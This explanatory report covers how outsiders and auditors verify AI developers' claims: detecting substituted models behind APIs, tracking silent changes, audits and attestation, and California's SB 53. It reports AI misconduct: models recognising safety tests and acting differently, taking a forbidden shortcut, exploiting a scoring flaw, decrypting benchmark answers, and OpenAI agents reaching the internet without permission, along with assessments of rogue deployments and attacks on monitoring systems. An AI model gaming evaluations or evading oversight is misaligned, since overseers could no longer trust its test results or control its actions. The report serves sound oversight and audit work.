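With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, at less than a dollar per check, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. A difference does not prove cheating, because a provider may have rounded the model's weights to save memory (quantization), added a hidden mark to the text, or made a programming mistake. But some of the endpoints were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been.

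A provider that wants to cheat can make the test much weaker. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a full model with answers from a rounded version of it. When 20% of the answers came from the rounded version, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest provider. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the full model.

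*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to catch partial substitution. The tester runs the advertised model locally and calculates how surprising each returned answer is to it, using the probabilities the model gives to each token. The score is

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.

An honest provider's choice of settings tends to shift all the scores together, so the tester first adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the scores balance around zero. After this adjustment, a substitute model still tends to produce some answers with unusual scores. The tester counts the answers that score above 3 and compares that count with what the genuine model produces under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

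The new test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 apparently honest endpoints. When a substitute supplied 10% of the answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time with 200 requests in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. Two older tests, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, caught nothing under the conditions used for the comparison. The new test failed completely in one combination, even with 400 requests. The substitute there was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with default settings.

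The method requires the model's weights, so it can't check a closed model such as Claude or GPT. Miao and colleagues avoid this by asking the model to choose at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models have habits when they do this. Say that the genuine model picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 tries, and the endpoint picks it in 15 of 50. If the two were the same model, the pooled rate of about 59% would lead the tester to expect 29 sevens rather than 15. A standard chi-squared test, which compares such counts with expected ones, puts the chance of a mismatch this large at less than 3 in 100,000. (These figures are invented.)

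The researchers used five such questions, asked each 50 times, and combined the results. They tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. For the four advertised models they examined in detail, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. But changing the system prompt or other settings could also make the test fail, even when the model was the same. A failed test is therefore evidence that something differs, but the tester still has to find out what.

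System prompts interfere less with a test that ignores the model's text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares which software tools a model chooses to call. The test detected the substituted model in all 630 pairs of model versions tried, and raised a false alarm 7% of the time when the provider had inserted its own system prompt. It also works when the customer's software receives only the model's actions.

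Substitution is a problem among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developers don't sell them. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed an identity check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but about 37% through three resellers. The paper treats a failed check as evidence of substitution, not proof, and doesn't infer the operator's intent.

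All these methods need a trusted copy for comparison. Outsiders checking a reseller can use the developer's own API. But they can't use these methods to check whether OpenAI or Anthropic sells the same model that it tested for its system card, because the tested copy exists only inside the company.

### A result can go out of date

Even a correct identification holds only for the day of the test. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for unannounced changes by sending endpoints the single letter "x" every hour and asking for one token in reply. Some providers also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each of several possible next tokens. The researchers averaged each token's values over two consecutive days separately, then averaged the absolute differences between the days across tokens. They reported a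 change only when this figure jumped at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level.

Over more than four months, the researchers watched 189 endpoints from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved models whose weights anyone can download. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so if changes come at random, about one endpoint in five changes within three months. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

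Watching one endpoint this way costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for hourly checks by the method of Gao and colleagues. But only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a text-only test that costs a thirtieth as much as the alternatives, and reports trying it on 131 endpoints.

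Neither method shows whether a change matters. New graphics chips can shift the probabilities slightly without making the model any less safe. A provider can also change the system's behaviour without changing the model. Chauvin and colleagues recall three incidents in 2025 in which someone altered the system prompt of Grok on X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A tester can run a cheap monitor and repeat the expensive safety test whenever the monitor shows a jump.

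### One name, several systems

Two customers can also get different systems on the same day. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its filters flagged some prompts before they reached the model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's own apps sent those prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer, while the API returned a refusal.

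Suppose a test has 100 questions and the filters flag ten. Fable 5 gets 81 of the other 90 right, and Opus 4.8 gets six of the flagged ten right. A tester using the app would report 87%, and one using the API would report 81%. Both figures would be accurate for the product tested, but neither would be Fable 5's score on all 100 questions. Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch in a log separate from the answer, so a tester could use the log to sort the answers by model.

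Casper and colleagues give this as a general weakness of outside tests, which can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it.

A developer can also give graders a special version, as Meta did when it entered a chat-tuned model on a leaderboard. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product built to pass its test, and the company hid that they polluted more on the road.

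### Volkswagen's test mode

In the United States, the official emissions test for cars takes place indoors, with the driven wheels on rollers and a driver following a fixed pattern of speeds. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected these conditions from signals such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and how long the engine had been running. When the signals matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

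Repeating the official test would never have exposed Volkswagen's software, however many cars the regulator tested. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen gave regulators other explanations for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its new diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

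A provider that sends known test questions to a better model would be doing what Volkswagen did. The remedy is also similar, since a tester can use ordinary accounts and fresh questions that look like real work. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test mode deliberately, whereas an AI model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone at the company intending it.

### Models that recognise a test

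*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and asked whether each was a test or real use. Two of its authors work at Britain's AI Security Institute. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. A score of 0.89 means the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 89% of the time.

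In each of the three largest developers' model families, the newest model scored highest. But the tests included many short questions, while the real conversations included more long coding sessions, so a model could have done fairly well by judging the format. The researchers also asked the models outright whether a conversation was a test. This shows what the models can do when prompted, but not whether they consider the question during an ordinary test or act differently as a result.

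Anthropic looks for signs that models act on recognizing a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated safety tests and scored how far any recognition of a test influenced what the model did. In 43% of the test records, the score was at least 6 out of 10, the level at which Anthropic linked the recognition to a concrete choice. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The card gives little idea of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much, as cheema points out.

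Models from more developers are learning to recognize when they are being tested. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that, within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues that also found little effect when reasoning models say they are being tested.

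*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside experiment in which models were given a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line changed the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, peralice calls it very tentative, and these figures come from a single artificial task. On a more ordinary programming task, Fable 5.2 exploited a flaw in the scoring with no such line in the prompt.

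An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), directly compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which did better in tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, raising it if the stated purpose was correct and lowering it if it was wrong.

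This may help to explain the shortcut experiment, because the added line mentioned behaviour as well as the benchmark. It also means that safety scores may be too low as well as too high, since a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may ignore a warning that it would have heeded in real use. Hsu and Arnesen could measure the gap because OpenAI holds records of real use. An outsider can instead copy the design of the shortcut experiment by running the same task with and without a line that reveals its purpose. A large difference in the results suggests that the score depends on what the model takes the task to be.

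Capability scores have the same problem. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained that way is weak evidence of how well the model searches.

Some testers have withheld results for this reason. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing full results from three kinds of extreme scenario, including blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 had shown clear signs of recognising all three, so the company did not trust its behaviour to be representative. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on another model's alignment for much the same reason. Both decisions were sensible, but they leave the public with no result for some of the most serious behaviour.

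### Who may run these tests?

A researcher who sends thousands of requests for dangerous information is hard to distinguish from someone who wants the information. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get round safeguards, and a developer that detects the requests may close the researcher's account. If the developer closes the accounts that get the most harmful answers before their trials finish, the completed trials will make the model look safer than it is.

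In January 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Reid Southen, a film artist, reported in IEEE Spectrum that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce scenes from well-known films, and that Midjourney had banned Southen from the service during their investigation. Two months later, more than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts.

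American law gives such testers partial protection. The main risk comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to access information do not exceed their authorised access under the Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. But the policy defines such research as work on security flaws, a definition that may not cover testing whether a chatbot lies, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. In October 2024 the US copyright authorities refused to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the law against breaking digital locks, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the platforms' control over access. None of these rules obliges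 a company to reopen a tester's account after closing it.

Developers can also block a test without banning anyone. According to Chauvin and colleagues, whose test uses only one token of output, OpenAI began to require at least 16 from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter on 24 September 2025. The test still worked through OpenAI's own API, and nothing suggests that OpenAI made the change because of the test. Cai and colleagues report that several large providers removed or restricted another feature after researchers used it to reconstruct hidden details of models. Those providers had a real security reason, but their changes also removed a source of evidence for auditors.

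Restrictions on where developers sell their models also affect research. Zhang and colleagues found 187 academic papers that used shadow APIs, most of them by authors in places such as China, where some of the official services are unavailable. If a shadow API served a substitute, a paper's safety results may describe a model that the paper never names. Some resellers' models scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness as the official version and others scored lower, so such results can overstate or understate the official model's harmfulness.

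Researchers can instead ask a developer for approved access, which protects them from a ban and may let them test with some safeguards switched off, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. But the developer then knows which accounts belong to testers and chooses what to give them. A tester with an ordinary account sees what other customers see but risks losing the account. A safe harbour would be most useful if it did not require testers to identify themselves before testing. They could file a dated plan with a third party, test through ordinary accounts, and then show the plan to the developer so that it could tell the research from an attack.

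## What can be checked only with access inside the company?

An outside test examines the answers a system gives. Many public claims are about things that can't be detected from those answers. Checking these claims requires inside access, meaning access to staff and to non-public material such as the model's weights, code, settings, logs and documents.

Only a company's dated records can show whether it followed a procedure, such as OpenAI's rule that staff may not widely use a model until it has passed an alignment evaluation. A customer who sees only refusals can't conclude that a filter covers all traffic, because another customer may connect through a cloud company or have an exemption. Users also can't test a promise that staff cannot read their conversations, because reading a conversation doesn't change it. UBS's subscribers could not have learned from their trades how many employees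 could see their information.

Outsiders know least about models that a company keeps for internal use, because they have no way to try them. The models that broke into Hugging Face were experimental. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a model's final version shortly before release could not have caught that incident, which happened much earlier in development.

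### Kinds of inside access

In 2024, Casper and colleagues divided access into several kinds. The narrowest is black-box access, which is what an ordinary customer has. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token. With white-box access, the tester can examine the model's weights and internal activity and retrain a copy. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, including training data, code, internal test results and records of how the company deploys it.

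Suppose a developer says it has made a model unable to explain how to produce a nerve agent. A black-box tester sees refusals, but a white-box tester can retrain a copy, as a thief who stole the weights might, and find out whether the knowledge returns. Checking whether the developer ran this test before release, as its policy required, takes access to the company's records. Company records provided most of the evidence in the trading cases, such as Barclays' emails and Liquidnet's missing certifications.

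Developers have good reason to worry about white-box access, because anyone who copies the weights has the model without its filters. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research from at least two leading AI companies. But auditors can do their work without a copy, either by using the company's devices on its premises or by sending in a program that runs on the weights and returns only the results. The arrangement should also keep the developer from seeing the test questions.

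Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious actors and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive. That justifies withholding the evidence from the public, but not from an auditor who has agreed to keep it confidential.

### Checking the developer's tests, or running new ones

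The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes between confirming a developer's own tests and running independent ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, got different results from these two kinds of evidence when it examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research.

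Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. It reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, and disclosed that it had gone back to five who first gave other answers. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic then told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so only 15 of the 16 had said the model did not meet the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

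A more serious weakness of the survey was that its lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a researcher who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. METR judged that Anthropic's evidence did not establish its conclusion, but still agreed that the risk was very low, because METR's own tests and months of public use had shown no sign of such abilities. METR would probably have rejected a conclusion it thinks is right if it had only checked Anthropic's evidence, and it would have missed an inaccurate public claim if it had only run its own tests.

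### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the company against relevant standards. Under this definition, both are based on deep and secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" here means no more than about a year behind the best models. Without the standards, a developer could pass the audit by promising very little and keeping that promise.

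They propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor could catch | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
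| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; interviews across the company | Careless safety work and selective reporting in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All models' weights; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion |
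| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections; several audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

At level 1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At level 2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Level 4 is meant to work even against a company that cheats at every opportunity, as arms-control inspections have to.

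Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026. Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with large investments soon. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies.

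Level 1 looks too low, judging by the trading cases. Barclays' documents described Liquidity Profiling well enough. The problem was what its staff did, and a level 1 auditor would probably not have seen that. Pipeline hid its affiliate on purpose, which level 2 assumes companies don't do. Even so, a level 2 auditor who sampled the trading records would have found the same firm on one side of most trades.

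Cost is a weaker objection to audits than it first appears. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. Deutsche Bank's $37 million penalty would have paid for 37 audits at $1 million each. A small company like Workado could hardly afford one, but outsiders could check its accuracy claim cheaply without access to the company.

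An accurate audit of one product can also give a misleading picture of the company. A developer may run an older version for some customers, a special version for a government and a more powerful one for its own staff. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

### One audit, step by step

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that reviews inside a company focus on trying to verify or falsify the developer's specific claims. In the invented example below, a developer claims that a filter screens every conversation with its chatbot and applies the strictest screening to customers whose past requests were suspicious. The reviewer decides to check the claim for September, when customers held 10 million conversations.

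1. The auditor reads the design document. It describes a single gateway that sends every message to the filter, and a risk rating for each customer that sets how strict the filter is. This tells the auditor what should happen and which records should exist.
2. An engineer opens the live settings on the machines that serve customers while the auditor watches. The filter is on. A screenshot or a test copy would not have been enough, because either could differ from the real system.
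3. The auditor asks for the list of exemptions, and for the code that reads it. The list contains 12 accounts, all belonging to the company's own safety testers. An exemption like the one FTX gave Alameda would appear here.
4. The auditor compares two sets of logs. The billing system recorded 10 million customer conversations, but the filter recorded only 9.94 million. The missing 60,000 came through a cloud partner whose traffic bypasses the gateway.
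5. The change history lists who altered the code, the settings and the customer ratings, and when. In August an employee moved one large customer from "high risk" to "low risk", although its requests had not changed.
6. The auditor interviews engineers separately and asks who can loosen the filter. One who works nights says that staff switch it off when the system is slow, most recently in July, with a command that leaves no entry in the change history.

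In step 4, the list of conversations has to come from something other than the filter. If the auditor had drawn a sample from the filter's own log, every conversation in it would have been screened. A random sample of 500 from the billing records would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 60,000 that bypassed the filter. But if only 100 had bypassed it, the chance would be 0.5%, so a full comparison is much better where the records allow it.

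The auditor can now report that the filter screened 99.4% of customers' conversations in September, that it missed one route, and that one customer had an unjustified rating. The developer can fix the system or correct its claim.

Only step 5 would have exposed Barclays' overrides. LX's written design was sound, subscribers' blocks were switched on, the favoured traders needed no exemption, and logs of the matching software would have shown it applying every block. But a history of changes to the buckets would have shown staff moving a trader from bucket 0 to bucket 5.

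But Barclays had no formal procedure for documenting overrides, so that history might have been incomplete. In that case, the auditor could have recalculated each trader's bucket from its trades and compared it with the one in use. The comparison would have revealed a trader whose trades put it in bucket 0 but which was labeled 5, even if nobody had recorded the change. The same recalculation would have caught Deutsche Bank's outdated rankings, which nobody had altered by hand.

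A filter that screened every conversation and blocked nothing would pass all of these steps, so to test how well the filter works, the auditor would also have to send it harmful requests and count how many it stopped. If the developer refused to show the change history without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should hold the refusal against the developer, as financial auditors do.

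The result also covers only September. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring settings continuously. An audit's conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed. Even a yearly check would have revealed within about twelve months that Liquidnet's working group had disbanded.

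### What outside reviewers have done so far

METR has done much of the published work that relies on access inside the company. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR read internal documents, got written answers and interviewed key employees. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits. Anthropic later gave METR the unredacted text of a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, and METR assessed whether the company had good reasons for its redactions (METR, 2026). Readers therefore know that someone outside the company has read the passages they can't see.

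A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and METR reports that this person found several new vulnerabilities. Customers could not have found them because they don't interact with those systems.

The broadest review, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' attempts to find and stop them. About two months after the review period ended, OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission. METR had warned about this kind of event,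 though that doesn't prove its whole analysis correct.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that the company would admit METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Apollo Research will look for attempts by models to subvert human control, including during internal use (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

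| Review | Time inside or under review | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's research-automation argument | 6 March to 27 April 2026 | Non-public supplement, survey questions, written answers | Anthropic could veto the review; it did not, and removed nothing |
| METR on four developers | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Most capable internal models and their reasoning; private information on use and monitoring | Companies could redact their information or leave silently, but could not veto the report |
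| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A few models, selected tests, many past transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, six staff | Training, tests and internal use, within agreed limits | OpenAI may request redactions; restrictions on what employees say |

Some of these limits apply to the claims that need inside access. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI keeps for internal use but can't publish results about it, so the public won't learn from this review whether OpenAI controls that model as it says it does. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may act on them.

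Apollo Research can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This makes some sense, because an employee may be mistaken. But under these terms, the night engineer's remark in the invented audit above would stay private unless the company confirmed it or the auditor found other evidence. Former employees provided evidence like that remark against Barclays and Pipeline. Apollo is still allowed to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

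METR gave the four developers the right to leave its joint review without an announcement, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. METR disclosed this exit right itself, and also said it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

Reviewers and developers disagree about how much access the newest programmes provide. OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. Researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme falls far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026), and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Anthropic said in October that it had begun giving a METR team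 "employee-like" access and that METR would publish the results.

### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor paid by its client has a reason to keep the client happy. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose auditors failed to stop enormous accounting frauds. They say payment should never depend on an audit's result, but that this isn't enough, because the auditor may still hope to be hired again.

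Financial auditing rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. AI auditors would struggle to meet either limit. A firm that earned all its income equally from six leading developers would get 16.7% from each. It would need ten equal clients to get down to 10%, and there may not be ten frontier developers willing to pay. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting a higher limit or using firms that also do other work. At level 3 and above, they want someone other than the audited company to pay.

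Refusing payment removes only part of the problem, because a reviewer still needs the company to give it access. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and will decide what they see. METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the silent exit and its judgement of which redactions to resist.

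Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. A possible takeover can also create a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire studies how models work internally, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which can be useful without being an audit.

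Brundage and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, since several of them work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that would carry out the audits they recommend. Their argument can be judged on its merits, but their views on how many audits are needed deserve some caution.

### Are there enough auditors?

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The White House published the dates on 3 December, four weeks before that deadline. The pledge is voluntary and doesn't set a date for the auditors to finish. A company could keep it by hiring an auditor and giving them very little access.

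METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Few people can judge whether a model is hiding an ability, and many of those who can have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues propose letting recent employees of developers do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such ties. They also want an accreditation scheme, so that companies can't respond to the shortage by hiring whoever is cheapest.

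The shortage is worse for some claims than for others. Working out whether a model deceives its testers takes rare skills. Comparing billing records with a filter's log, or checking who can open users' conversations, is ordinary work for people who audit banks' computer systems. Anthropic has engaged Accenture, a large consulting firm, along with METR and SecureBio. Most of what the trading venues got wrong was the kind of thing ordinary auditors check.

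### Proofs that reveal less

Technical methods such as attestation by secure hardware could let a developer prove some facts without letting a person inspect its systems. Some chips can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip holds a secret signing key from its manufacturer.

To test a model this way, the developer loads the encrypted weights into the enclave and the auditor loads the encrypted questions, so neither sees the other's data. The chip calculates a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. It then runs the test and signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the score. If the machines that serve customers sign the same fingerprint, a customer can confirm that the developer is selling the model it tested. No outside test of a closed model can establish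 this.

Running a language model in an enclave takes little extra computing. In 2024 benchmarks on Nvidia's H100 chips, it slowed most queries by less than 7%. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried such an arrangement on H100s, using software from OpenMined, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Adapting it to a model spread over thousands of chips would be much harder.

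Enclaves are also weakest against the machine's owner, who here is the developer. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract signing keys using equipment costing less than $1,000. A developer with those keys could sign a false statement. For level 4, Brundage and colleagues would have inspectors take apart a sample of the chips to look for tampering.

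Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of a sealed chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the test, turns every step of the calculation into equations, and uses them to produce a short proof that the committed weights gave the stated answers. The auditor checks the proof at a few random points, which would almost certainly expose even a single false step. This lets the auditor confirm that the calculation was correct without learning anything else about the weights.

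These proofs take far more computing than the test itself. In 2024 a system called zkLLM could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, proving 1,000 short answers would take about 250 hours on one machine. Newer systems may be faster, but the leading models are much larger, and an agent that works for hours produces far more text than a short answer.

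Both methods can prove that a particular calculation took place, but not that the questions were good, that a committee met, or that staff left a customer's rating alone. At Barclays, an enclave would have signed a true statement that LX's software had looked up a trader's bucket, found a 5 and made the match, even if staff had changed the rating to 5 by hand.

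## What does the law now require of AI developers' statements?

California's SB 53, the first American law aimed at the most advanced AI models, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage severe risks and forbids them to mislead people about it. It gives no outsider a right to test a model. METR and Apollo Research work inside AI companies because the companies agreed to let them in. European regulators have had the right to test models since August 2026. Older laws on advertising and selling shares also apply to developers and cover many subjects that the new laws leave out.

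### California makes the safety framework binding

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Breaking the framework violates the law even if the developer has misled nobody. The developer may change the framework, but it must publish the new version and the reasons for it within 30 days of any material change. It can therefore still drop a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its commitment to pause.

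Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that large developers must include the results of any catastrophic risk assessment and describe the role of outside evaluators. A developer can meet this duty in its system card, so a document that companies once published by choice now has legal force. A separate state law requires developers to post documentation about the data they used to train generative AI, according to the official digest on CalMatters' page for the bill.

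A large developer must send a state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public does not see these summaries.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of a few ways, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

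Lawmakers also narrowed the duty to report incidents, limiting some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI may not have had to report the escape on that ground. It could still have had to report it if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

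### What counts as a false statement in California

The law forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban covers interviews and blog posts as well as the required documents.

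DLA Piper (2025) quotes the exception, which covers a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer must meet both conditions. Suppose a company's head of safety tells a newspaper that a second system monitors every internal session with a new model. She believes this, so she is speaking in good faith, but a report in her inbox shows that a tenth of the sessions bypass the monitor. A court could well find that she should have read the report first. If the bypass came from a fault that nobody had noticed despite regular checks, the statement would probably be lawful, but repeating it after engineers had found the fault would not be.

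The standard is therefore close to the negligence rule that the SEC used against trading venues, and is much easier for a regulator to meet than one that requires proof of intent to deceive. But the law's narrow subject matter excludes many of the known gaps between claims and behavior, including those involving Workado's accuracy figure, Meta's leaderboard entry and X's promise about Grok's images, none of which concerned catastrophic risk. The law does cover the dispute over whether OpenAI followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

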